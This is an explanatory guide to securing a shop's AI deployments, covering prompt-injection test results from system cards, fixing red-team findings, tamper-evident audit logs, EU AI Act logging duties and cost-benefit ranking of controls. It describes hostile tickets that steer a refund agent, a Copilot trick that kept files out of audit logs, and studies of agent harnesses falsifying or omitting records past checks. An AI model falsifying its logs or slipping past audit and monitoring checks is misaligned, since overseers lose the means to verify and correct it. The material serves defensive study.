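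These figures have other limitations. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of its higher rate. The judges never saw attacks that the first automatic check missed, so the true rates could be higher. The study also left out the filters and instructions that a company would add to its own product, which could lower the rates. The harms tested are mostly forbidden text, so the results are more relevant to the shop's chatbot than to its refunds.

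### What model makers report about prompt injection

Developers publish their own test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Some recent cards break down prompt injection results by the number of attempts and the kind of software the model operates. VentureBeat reported such figures for Claude Opus 4.6, The Decoder for Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* for GPT-5.6 Sol.

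| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Operating a graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
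| **Claude Opus 5** | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Attacks by GPT-Red, direct | 0.05% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Attacks by GPT-Red, indirect | 3.77% |

A single figure per model isn't enough. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but most attacks succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. The shop should therefore look for the test that most resembles its own deployment. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser test, but that result is still consistent with such attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

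System cards from September 2026 report further progress. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Comparing models from different companies is harder because they may be tested with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, covering 37 scenarios, and chose ones that worked on several models. It tested the Claude models with their standard classifiers and fallback model but without special protection against prompt injection. Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested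 other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

The benchmark may also favour models that were not in the competitions. Participants tailored their attacks to the competition models, and Anthropic notes that those models usually do worse on the benchmark as a result. Gray Swan runs new competitions and updates the attacks to keep the benchmark current.

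The probability that a company will suffer a breach depends not only on these percentages but also on how many people attack it, what the model can access and which other controls are in place.

### Turning findings into protection

Criminals can exploit a flaw that a red team has found until someone fixes it, so every finding needs an owner, a deadline and a fix. Suppose the testers show that the operations agent will send a refund to a new card if a ticket words the request in a certain way. Adding that wording to a filter would stop only tickets that use it, but removing the card number from the refund tool's arguments would stop the attack however the ticket is worded.

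The testers then repeat the attack to check the fix. If the attack only worked some of the time, one failure is weak evidence that the fix worked. An attack that succeeds on 20% of attempts without a fix would fail 14 times in a row only about 4% of the time, so 14 straight failures are reasonable evidence that the fix has had some effect. The testers should also try to get around the fix, as an adaptive attacker would.

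Each successful attack becomes a regression test, which the shop runs automatically after every change to check that the problem hasn't returned. For the refund attack, the test would send the ticket to a test copy of the system and check that no money went to another card. As these tests accumulate, they eventually develop the same weakness as a fixed-list scanner. The shop should keep some attacks hidden from the people who tune its filters, because otherwise the filters may end up blocking little besides the test cases.

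Even a clean red-teaming result may no longer hold when the deployment changes. In Franco's pooled comparison, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% for Fable 5 to 8.2% for Fable 5.1, and most of that rise came from the simple persuasive rewording. Attacks on child safety became less successful. A company that upgraded and relied on its old test would have underestimated the overall success rate and overestimated the rate for child safety attacks.

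Changes to tools and data can matter more than a new model. If the shop lets its agent edit customers' bank details, the old refund tests won't cover this. Connecting a chatbot to order records leaves a similar gap in its tests. Each of these changes needs a new test plan that covers the new harms, while a small edit to the system prompt may need only the regression tests and a scanner.

To know when a result no longer applies, the shop has to record what it tested, including the versions of the model, harness, prompts, tools and filters. It should also set a date for the next test even if it plans no changes, because a supplier may update the model and attackers will keep finding new methods.

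## Audit tools: keeping evidence that others can check

A red-team report describes how the operations agent behaved under attack during one week. If a customer disputes a refund six months later, the shop needs evidence of what the agent did when it handled that refund, and may have to convince someone who has no reason to trust the shop. Audit tools are supposed to supply this evidence, but much of what they store is the agent software's own record of its actions.

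### Four things an auditor may ask for

| Request | Example at the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **A record of events** | The log entry for one refund | Whether the entry is true and nothing is missing |
| **Proof that a control operated** | Every refund above €100 in March, each with its approval | Whether the manager read what they approved |
| **A test report** | The attacks tried in May and how many succeeded | Other attacks and later versions |
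| **A certificate about management** | An outside body's finding that the shop assigns and reviews responsibility for AI | How any one deployment behaves |

Companies often offer one kind of evidence when an auditor needs another. For example, teams may produce an organisation chart to prove that people oversee a system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the evidence is instead a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the event that triggers a review, and a record of what followed.

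To check the approval rule, the auditor should pick refunds from the payment company's list and ask for the matching approvals. Picking them from the agent's log would miss any refund not recorded there.

Some of the evidence is about decisions made long before the disputed event. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends keeping approvals and waivers in the same record as technical changes. If a manager let the shop launch a new prompt without repeating the refund tests, that waiver should be recorded with the prompt's version number, because an investigator probably won't find it in an old email.

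### What to record for one tool call

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed, which texts the model had read, which software versions were running, and which other agent, if any, had passed on the task. An entry for the shop's agent might look like this:

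```
entry            20418
started          2026-11-12 14:07:31 UTC
asked by         employee E-117, ticket 5520
agent            refund agent, harness 3.2, system prompt 14
model            provider's exact version name
text read        ticket 5520, refund policy 7
proposed call    refund(payment 88213, €140, card ending 4417)
rule             refund rule 5, line 4: daily total above €100
decision         ASK
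approver         manager M-09 at 14:09:02, for this exact call
call sent        refund(payment 88213, €140, card ending 4417)
result           payment system created refund R-55102, €140
delegated by     none
previous entry   fingerprint 41b7...
```

The log needs separate lines for the proposed call and the call sent because software between the model and the payment system may change the request. If the amounts differ, an investigator knows that the model didn't choose the final one. The approver's line should carry a digital signature, as Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend, since anyone who can write to the log could type "manager M-09".

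Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of the entry because it varies between models, may contain private information and is sometimes subject to a provider's contract terms. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for a gateway that checks signed authorisations, would add the result of every condition in the rule. The shop could then show that the software had checked the card as well as the amount.

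Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched an ordinary text log for checks by a guardrail and got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search by field returned just the relevant entry. Their text log was very simple, so a good commercial logging product would probably do better.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text gives a different fingerprint, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

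*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> followed by *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the new entry, *h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> the previous fingerprint and *H* the hash function.

A toy function can show the effect. Starting with a fingerprint of zero, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the refund in euros and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint | If someone changes the second refund to €85 |
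|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | €60 | 0 × 7 + 60 = 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **2** | €25 | 60 × 7 + 25 = 445 | 45 | 05 |
| **3** | €40 | 45 × 7 + 40 = 355 | 55 | 75 |

An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 05 for the second entry, while the log still has 45. The forger can replace 45 with 05, but then the third fingerprint is wrong, and so is every later one. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate them all, and the forged log will then pass the auditor's check. The auditor can detect the forgery only if an outsider already holds the old final fingerprint, 55.

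The shop could email the latest fingerprint to its accountant every evening. The accountant could then tell if anyone altered, removed or reordered that day's entries after the email was sent, but could not detect earlier changes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A plain chain detected every reordering and nine of the ten edits and deletions. It missed the one at the last entry because no later entry could reveal the change. It also missed every "fork", where an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people, because each version is consistent on its own.

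Sealing entries in batches and publishing a fingerprint of each batch on a public blockchain exposed all of these. The full system added about 48 millionths of a second to a typical entry, and the researchers project that publishing will cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. Few companies need the blockchain. The researchers accept that a chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits, and that two companies can instead agree on a timestamping service. A public blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute never agreed on whom to trust.

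### A valid chain around a false record

A chain protects an entry only after it is written, and for an agent the harness usually does the writing. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it. The other 13 kept no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model from another company also found no framework that passed.

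The researchers then added a hash chain to the coding harness aider and made the harness falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain correctly verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

Records can also mislead when nobody intends it. The harness SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 GPT-5.5 runs without interference from the researchers, SWE-agent rejected and left out replies for this or one other reason. Across all harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

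Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can notice that a record has been altered. They took 115 records and altered a copy of each in one place, for example by deleting a message or reporting a failed test as passed. They refined the alterations until a strong model that saw both versions side by side couldn't pick out the altered one. Then they gave single records to three models and to human readers.

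| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 49% | 5% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 49% | 20% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 85% | 42% |
| **Majority of three people** | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less useful than it looks, because if one record in 100 were false, only about 2% of the records it flagged would actually be false. Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected seven of the 14 records with a missing reply and five of the 13 faithful ones, which is close to guessing.

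The records were still useful for finding faults. The models correctly named what had gone wrong in 74% to 91% of the original runs. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words. If the shop has an LLM summarise an incident and it describes a refund as "confirmed by the logs", someone should check who wrote those logs.

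### Comparing two logs

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second log that the harness can't change. It records the messages between the harness and the model, as well as the programs that start and the files that change on the machine. Software then compares the two logs to find events the harness left out, which appear only in the second log, and entries it invented or rewrote, which appear only in its own.

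For the strictest test, the team fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 runs driven by GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for inventions flagged none of the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15, all correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. But 19 runs had refused replies, so this check may miss some gaps of this kind.

An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations but, with only the exemptions named in advance, also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sends the final tool result back to the model. After the researchers extended the exemptions, one false alarm remained. A company that adopts this method can expect to make similar adjustments for each log format.

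The team also gave a model the rules and asked it to add false passages that the rules would miss. The rules caught all 65 attempts that used new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. After a small change, the rules caught the repeated sentences too, but they also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

A harness might also send false results to both the model and the log. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness report failed tests to the model as passed, so the messages in the second log contained the same false results. Tests failed in 11 of those runs, and the operating system's record of how each test program ended exposed the false reports in all 11.

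The method still depends on an honest operator, because a company that controls both logs could rewrite both. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the second log exactly. They tested only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so we don't know how well the comparison works for refunds and email.

The shop already has a second log for refunds, because the payment company keeps a list that the agent can't edit. A program can compare the two logs every night. If the payment company lists 41 refunds and the agent's log has 40, somebody should track down the missing one promptly. The mail server's records allow the same check for emails. To check what text the agent read, the shop would need a log at its model gateway, kept where the harness can't write to it.

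### Entries that never reach the log

Even if nobody tampers with a log, it can lose entries when several programs write to it at once, for instance because one overwrites another's line. Jing measured this in the log of the four-role system for controlling agents, which lost 9.66% of its records with two programs writing, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. The log was complete when programs wrote one at a time, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

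These figures come from one prototype. Jing fixed it by making programs write to the log one at a time and confirm that each entry was on the disk. Losses fell to zero, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. Jing also found that the software silently skipped damaged lines when it read the log. The shop's software should count and report such lines.

A crash can also erase an entry if the agent acts before the entry reaches the disk. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much waiting for the disk slows things down. With four parallel processes, a typical decision took 0.14 milliseconds without the wait and 16 milliseconds with it, and capacity fell from about 27,000 decisions a second to about 240. An agent that handles 500 tickets a day can easily wait for every entry, but a busy gateway might have to limit the wait to payments and deletions.

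Suppliers' logs have gaps too. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log naming it. The user only had to ask Copilot not to link to the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman explains that he found the gap without looking for a flaw and that it could also appear by chance. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential plans this way without leaving a record of which files they had read.

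Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that it had no plans to notify customers. Michael Bargury of Zenity had described the problem at a security conference a year earlier, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that when the trick was repeated after the fix, the log named the files. The fix doesn't restore the missing names in older entries, so a company investigating a leak from early 2025 can't treat a file's absence from the log as proof that nobody opened it through Copilot.

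A similar gap came back after a fix. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log four kinds of administrative change, including removing an agent's login requirement and switching off its conversation log. After a fix in October 2025 the tool logged all four, but logging for two of them soon became unreliable again. In March 2026 Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring, but any customer can copy its method, which is to perform each action that the supplier promises to log, wait a day and search for the entry. The shop should repeat this test after updates and include odd requests such as Korman's.

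### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring tool could be both.

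| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | In practice, the provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| **19** | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| **26(6)** | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires records of events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists specific contents for these records only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. The retention periods in activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* must both suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change them.

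None of this applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The requirements for AI built into products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the whole part of the Act that contains these three articles.

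The shop's deployments are probably not high-risk. That could change if the shop used the document assistant to rank job applicants. As a deployer, it would then have to keep only the logs under its control, but it would be wise to negotiate a contract that gives it access to the supplier's logs.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a hash chain or a second log, so a system could comply and still produce records that an outsider can't check. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual technical logs don't satisfy the article when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or weak oversight. Regulators may not accept this reading of the law.

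### What certificates examine

Buyers often ask suppliers for a certificate instead of logs. Three common schemes look at quite different things.

| Scheme | What the outside party examines | What it leaves open about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | How an organisation manages AI, including responsibilities, risk assessment and regular review | Whether any particular product resists them |
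| **SOC 2** | A service company's controls over security and, if it chooses, areas such as privacy | Whether text can manipulate an agent while every control runs normally |
| **AIUC-1** | Policies and safeguards for AI agents, together with technical tests | Attacks the testers didn't try, and later versions |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for management systems. A company can meet it by finding risks, assigning someone to each and reviewing the results, even if attacks on its chatbot often succeed and management has decided to accept that risk.

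A SOC 2 audit produces an accountant's report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A Type 2 report is good evidence that a supplier removed former employees' access on time. It could also confirm that a manager approved every refund above €100, but a hostile ticket could obtain a €60 refund without breaking that control.

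AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents. It is the most relevant of the three to robustness because it includes technical tests, though these have the same limits as any red-teaming exercise.

For all three, the shop should read the scope before the result. A supplier's certificate may cover its main chat product but not the agent the shop wants to buy. A SOC 2 report also lists exceptions, the cases where a control failed, which can be more informative than the accountant's overall opinion.

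### How much to keep, and for how long

A complete log helps investigators, but it can also help an opponent in court. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show which files Copilot consulted, the other side in a lawsuit could demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly during a search.

The shop can keep the sample entry for as long as customers may dispute a refund, even if it deletes prompts and tickets early to limit leaks. But deleting text would break a hash chain computed over the text itself, so Bindschaedler and colleagues store the content separately and chain only its fingerprint and a few basic facts. The chain still verifies after a deletion, and if a customer produces their own copy of an email, the shop can check it against the fingerprint.

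Racioppi suggests replacing sensitive values with hashes, but Beshane warns that hashing doesn't protect a value that has few possibilities. The last four digits of a card have only 10,000 possible combinations, so anyone with the log could hash them all and find the match. Combining each value with a long random number before hashing, and storing that number outside the log, prevents this.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each entry's content with its own key, so the shop could show an auditor three entries out of a thousand. Destroying an entry's key makes its content permanently unreadable only if the shop also destroys or replaces the batch key, because the software can use the batch key to derive the entry's key again. Whether that counts as erasure under EU data protection law depends on the case.

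Deployers need to check retention settings against the exact period required. Microsoft keeps its pay-as-you-go audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days. Six calendar months last at least 181 days, so a deployer that must keep a high-risk system's logs for six months would lose them at least a day too early if it relied on this setting alone.

### Reconstructing an incident from the records

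The shop can test its records by reconstructing one past incident from them. It should choose a case whose facts it knows from elsewhere, such as a wrong refund that a customer reported three months ago. The investigator should be someone who had no part in it, and for half a day they may use only the records, without asking colleagues. They try to answer these questions:

1. Who made the request, and which texts did the model read before it acted?
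2. Which versions of the model, system prompt, harness and refund rule were running?
3. What did the model propose, which rule applied and what did the software decide?
4. Who approved the refund, and what did the approval cover?
5. What did the payment system do?
6. Who had approved the latest change to the agent, and had anyone waived a test?

Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar investigation at an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable mortgage. They warn that in many organisations the answers to the second and sixth questions are scattered across configuration files, development tools and email. If an investigator has to ask a colleague where something is, the records have a gap, even if the colleague knows the answer.

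The shop then compares the reconstruction with the customer's complaint and the payment company's list. It can repeat the exercise on a copy of the log after someone has secretly removed one refund and recalculated the chain. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that the investigator won't notice the removal by reading the log, so the shop has to detect it through the nightly comparison with the payment company.

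## How to choose which protection to add first

Few organisations can afford every control at once. A sensible order is to meet legal duties first, then remove access that nobody needs, and then add whichever control reduces expected loss the most per euro spent.

Legal duties come first because an organisation can't skip them to save money. In the NIST guide *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) include laws among the criteria for judging a risk, and warn that the risk with the largest exposure isn't always the top priority. For example, if the shop's document assistant ranked job applicants, the shop would have to keep the assistant's logs once the postponed EU rules apply, even if it expected no losses without them.

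Removing access usually takes little work. A developer might need a day to delete the operations agent's general database tool, so the shop should do this before it estimates any losses.

### Expected loss for the three deployments

Expected annual loss is the number of events per year multiplied by the average cost per event. ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the example of a company with five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, an expected loss of €75,000. Antivirus software that stops 80% of them saves €60,000 a year. If the software costs €25,000 a year, it saves €2.40 for every euro spent.

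The drawbacks of a control include its price and, according to *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), less useful replies, refusals of harmless requests, and delay.

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose the shop's document assistant leaks data four times a year and each leak costs €200,000, for an expected loss of €800,000 a year. A filter that stops half of the leaks saves €400,000. Permission checks and closed outward channels that together stop 85% of the leaks save €680,000, leaving an expected loss of €120,000. Adding the filter after them would save only half of that remainder, or €60,000. If the filter costs €80,000 a year, it is worth buying as the only protection, but adding it to the others loses €20,000 a year.

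The operations agent causes two destructive events a year, which cost €500,000 each, so the expected loss is €1 million a year. A filter prevents only 20% of this loss, because most of the events happen when the agent misreads an honest employee's request. Scoped permissions, approvals and backups prevent 80%.

Visitors get the shop's chatbot to write something offensive ten times a year, and each case costs €5,000 in staff time and lost business. A content filter prevents 70% of this €50,000 annual loss. It costs €8,000 a year and wrongly blocks 0.1% of 5,000 messages a day, or 1,825 a year. If each wrongly blocked message creates €4 of extra staff work, the filter's full cost is €15,300 a year. The shop could instead limit the chatbot to fixed answers, which would prevent 90% of the loss but create €40,000 of extra work for staff, who would have to answer more questions themselves.

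| Deployment | Control | Saves per year | Costs per year | Saved per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Document assistant** | Permission checks and closed channels | €680,000 | €100,000 | €6.80 |
| | Filter | €400,000 | €80,000 | €5.00 |
| **Operations agent** | Scoped permissions, approvals and backups | €800,000 | €160,000 | €5.00 |
| | Filter | €200,000 | €80,000 | €2.50 |
| **Support chatbot** | Content filter | €35,000 | €15,300 | €2.29 |
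| | Fixed answers only | €45,000 | €40,000 | €1.13 |

The shop should recalculate the remaining rows after each purchase, as the document assistant's filter shows. Savings per euro are a good guide when the shop is choosing among many controls on one budget. When it is choosing between two controls, it should also compare their savings after costs. At €50,000, the document assistant's filter would save €8 per euro, more than the permission checks do, but the permission checks would leave the shop €230,000 a year better off than the filter.

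The operations agent's three controls also need separate estimates, because one may provide most of the saving. Permissions and approvals reduce the number of events, while a backup reduces the cost of each one. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) compares sets of controls on one prompt injection path, using a common severity scale that runs to 10. Hardening the main steps an attacker needs before execution lowered the score from 7.5 to 6.5, while hardening the execution step lowered it to 5.3, with or without the other set. The method seems to count only the hardest part of the path, so the scores don't show how useful a second set would be if the first failed.

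### What would reverse each ranking

For the document assistant, the filter would come first if the permission checks and closed channels stopped less than 62.5% of the leaks. This could easily happen, for example if three of the four leaks were employees pasting files into outside chatbots. Those controls could then act only on the fourth leak and would save at most €170,000. In that case, the shop should start with an approved chatbot and data-loss prevention.

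For the operations agent, the filter would have to prevent more than 40% of the loss, or the other controls would have to cost more than €320,000. The filter could prevent that much if most destructive events come from hostile tickets with familiar wording. The other controls could cost that much if the approval rule sends managers far more requests than the shop expected.

The ranking of protections for the chatbot depends mainly on the filter's false-positive rate. At 1%, the filter would wrongly block 18,250 messages a year and cost €81,000 in all, more than the loss it is meant to prevent. Fixed answers become the better choice once the rate reaches about 0.3%. The ranking would also change if the shop let the chatbot look up orders. Even one €200,000 leak every two years would add €100,000 to the expected annual loss, twice the cost of the offensive replies, so permission checks would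 probably come first.

The number of events and their cost are the hardest figures to estimate, but they don't affect the ranking within a deployment, because they change the savings from both controls by the same proportion. Permission checks rank above the filter whether a leak costs €20,000 or €2 million. The expected loss does, however, affect whether a control is worth buying. The permission checks pay for themselves if the expected loss is above about €118,000, so they would still be worth buying if the shop's estimate of €800,000 were six times too high.

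Comparisons between deployments are less certain. Based on these figures, the shop should protect the document assistant before the operations agent, but the order reverses if a destructive event costs more than €680,000.

### Where to find realistic figures

ENISA recommends estimating how often an incident happens from the organisation's own history, where it exists. If attackers knocked a website offline six times in five years, the yearly rate is 6/5, or 1.2. ENISA also reprints a warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier about relying on estimated odds. If an embarrassing incident would cost $20 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a year, the company should spend at most $2,000 a year to prevent it. But if a vendor finds an analysis that puts the odds at one in 1,000, a product costing $20,000 a year can seem worth buying.

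Published averages can't replace the figures a small shop lacks. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) covers 602 organisations that had data breaches. The average breach cost $4.99 million, and prompt injection attacks cost an average of $5.89 million. Joos (2026) adds that incidents involving AI averaged $5.33 million, compared with $4.70 million for other incidents. Because every organisation in the study had a breach, these figures don't show how often breaches occur per year, and companies with AI incidents may differ from the rest in size or industry.

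The same study found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This fits the advice to deal with access first, but it doesn't show how many breaches those controls would have prevented. Many organisations without an AI-related breach must have lacked access controls too, since only 40% of organisations in the study reported using them on AI models and data.

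### When the best return leaves too much risk

The shop should set a limit on the loss it will accept as well as comparing savings, because average losses don't show whether a single event would ruin it. One €50 million event every 100 years and 50 events a year at €10,000 each both average €500,000 a year, but the shop could survive only the smaller ones.

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, applies such a limit to a refund system, also with invented figures. One refund in 100 is unsafe, each unsafe refund costs $200, and the owner accepts an expected loss of up to $300,000 a year. Without controls, a pilot with 300 refunds a day has an expected annual loss of $219,000, which is within the limit. At the planned 1,644 refunds a day, the expected loss is $1.2 million, so a control has to stop about 75% of the unsafe refunds to meet the limit. Staff who can review 600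 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones among them would stop only 31%, and the pilot could go perfectly without revealing this shortfall.

Srivastava then compares several designs. Automated checks that refer doubtful refunds to a person have the highest net value, about $2.0 million a year, but leave an expected loss of $333,033. Capping the system at 1,400 refunds a day lowers the expected loss to $283,605, but also lowers the net value to $1.7 million. An owner who wants to stay within the limit has to accept the lower value. An audit after payment leaves more than $1 million of expected loss, because it finds bad refunds only after the money has been paid and recovers only some of it.

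### What a red-team test is worth

A test is worth paying for if its result could change what the shop does. Suppose a control costs €100,000 and saves €200,000 if it stops attackers but only €20,000 if they can get past it, and both outcomes are equally likely. If the shop buys it without testing, it gains €100,000 half the time and loses €80,000 the other half, for an average gain of €10,000. If the shop runs a perfect test first, it buys the control only when it works. It then gains €100,000 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average gain of €50,000. The test is therefore worth up to €40,000.

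Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one is right 80% of the time, the shop gains an average of €32,000 by following it, so the test is worth €22,000. If it is right less than about 56% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the shop would do at least as well by buying the control regardless of the result.

Even a perfect test is worthless if its result wouldn't change the decision. If the control cost €15,000, it would pay for itself in either case, so the shop should buy it without testing first.

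*Value of Information for Security Decisions* simulates a company that can buy full data-loss prevention for $300,000, buy a smaller version for $120,000 or accept the risk. With an 8% yearly chance of data theft, a penetration test that detects 75% of real problems and raises false alarms in 10% of other cases is worth about $26,000. The test in the example costs $50,000, so the company shouldn't buy it. At a 2% chance of theft, the test is worth nothing, because the company would accept the risk whatever the result. The simulation treats the test as a forecast of whether a theft will happen that year. A real test finds weaknesses but can't predict whether anyone will exploit them, so it may be worth even less for this decision.

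A company's policy can also make a test pointless. In one of Srivastava's examples, a $140,000 pilot of an agent that issues refunds after approval seems to provide information worth $335,104, but the company's risk policy forbids the planned expansion whatever the pilot finds. Srivastava recommends changing the plan before deciding whether to pay for a pilot.

Before ordering a test, the shop should write down what it would do after a good result and after a bad one. A red team's list of working attacks can be useful even if the shop has already bought the control, as long as someone has the time and authority to fix what the testers find.

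### Why a second layer may add little

Layers seem to multiply protection. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, both miss only 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) extends this calculation to ten independent safeguards, which would all fail together once in ten billion times if each failed 10% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same calculation and notes that everyone recommends using layers without stating how much a layer is worth.

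The two filters' combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that also get past the second. If the first filter misses 10% of attacks and half of those also get past the second, the two together miss 5%, five times the predicted 1%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this effect on 560 agent actions that a good check should block, such as deleting a production database. The table compares two pairs of layers.

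| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if unrelated | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two LLM judges** | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| **Fixed rules and an LLM judge** | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The fixed rules look for patterns in the text of an action and don't use a language model, which probably explains why they make different mistakes. The two judges came from the same company, but pairing judges from different companies helped little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests, especially if both were accurate overall. One pair, from Google and Writer, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have announced no link between the models.

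A layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, the layer missed 20% fewer actions by itself but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions, yet caught two or three that each group of judges had let through. In these figures, a referral to a person counts as a miss. A vendor that counts referrals as successes assumes that the customer has someone to deal with them.

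Yang found no clear connection between the failures of rules and those of judges, but this doesn't establish that they fail independently. The rules missed 53% of a set of cloud actions they weren't written for. The tests also didn't include attacks adapted to the layers. An adaptive attacker can find a way past each filter separately, then combine these methods in one attack. EchoLeak, for example, got past three of Copilot's defences with a single email.

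Strong safeguards rarely fail, so it is hard to measure how often they fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) had this problem with a guard model that blocked 96% of attacks. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) describes it as an open question whether an agent's protections fail independently enough to justify relying on several of them.

The shop's estimate that a filter would save another €60,000 on the document assistant assumes the filter stops half of the leaks that get past the permission checks. If those leaks are harder to recognise and it stops only a quarter, it would save €30,000. The shop can measure what a layer adds by running the same attacks through the whole system with the layer on and then off, and comparing how many succeed.

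The best second layer usually checks something different from the first or stops a different attacker. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend source checks and least privilege to defend against people who plant text in documents, and separation of duties and audit logs to defend against insiders. For example, a better ticket filter wouldn't stop an administrator from editing the refund rule.

### Using the AI Defense Matrix to find gaps

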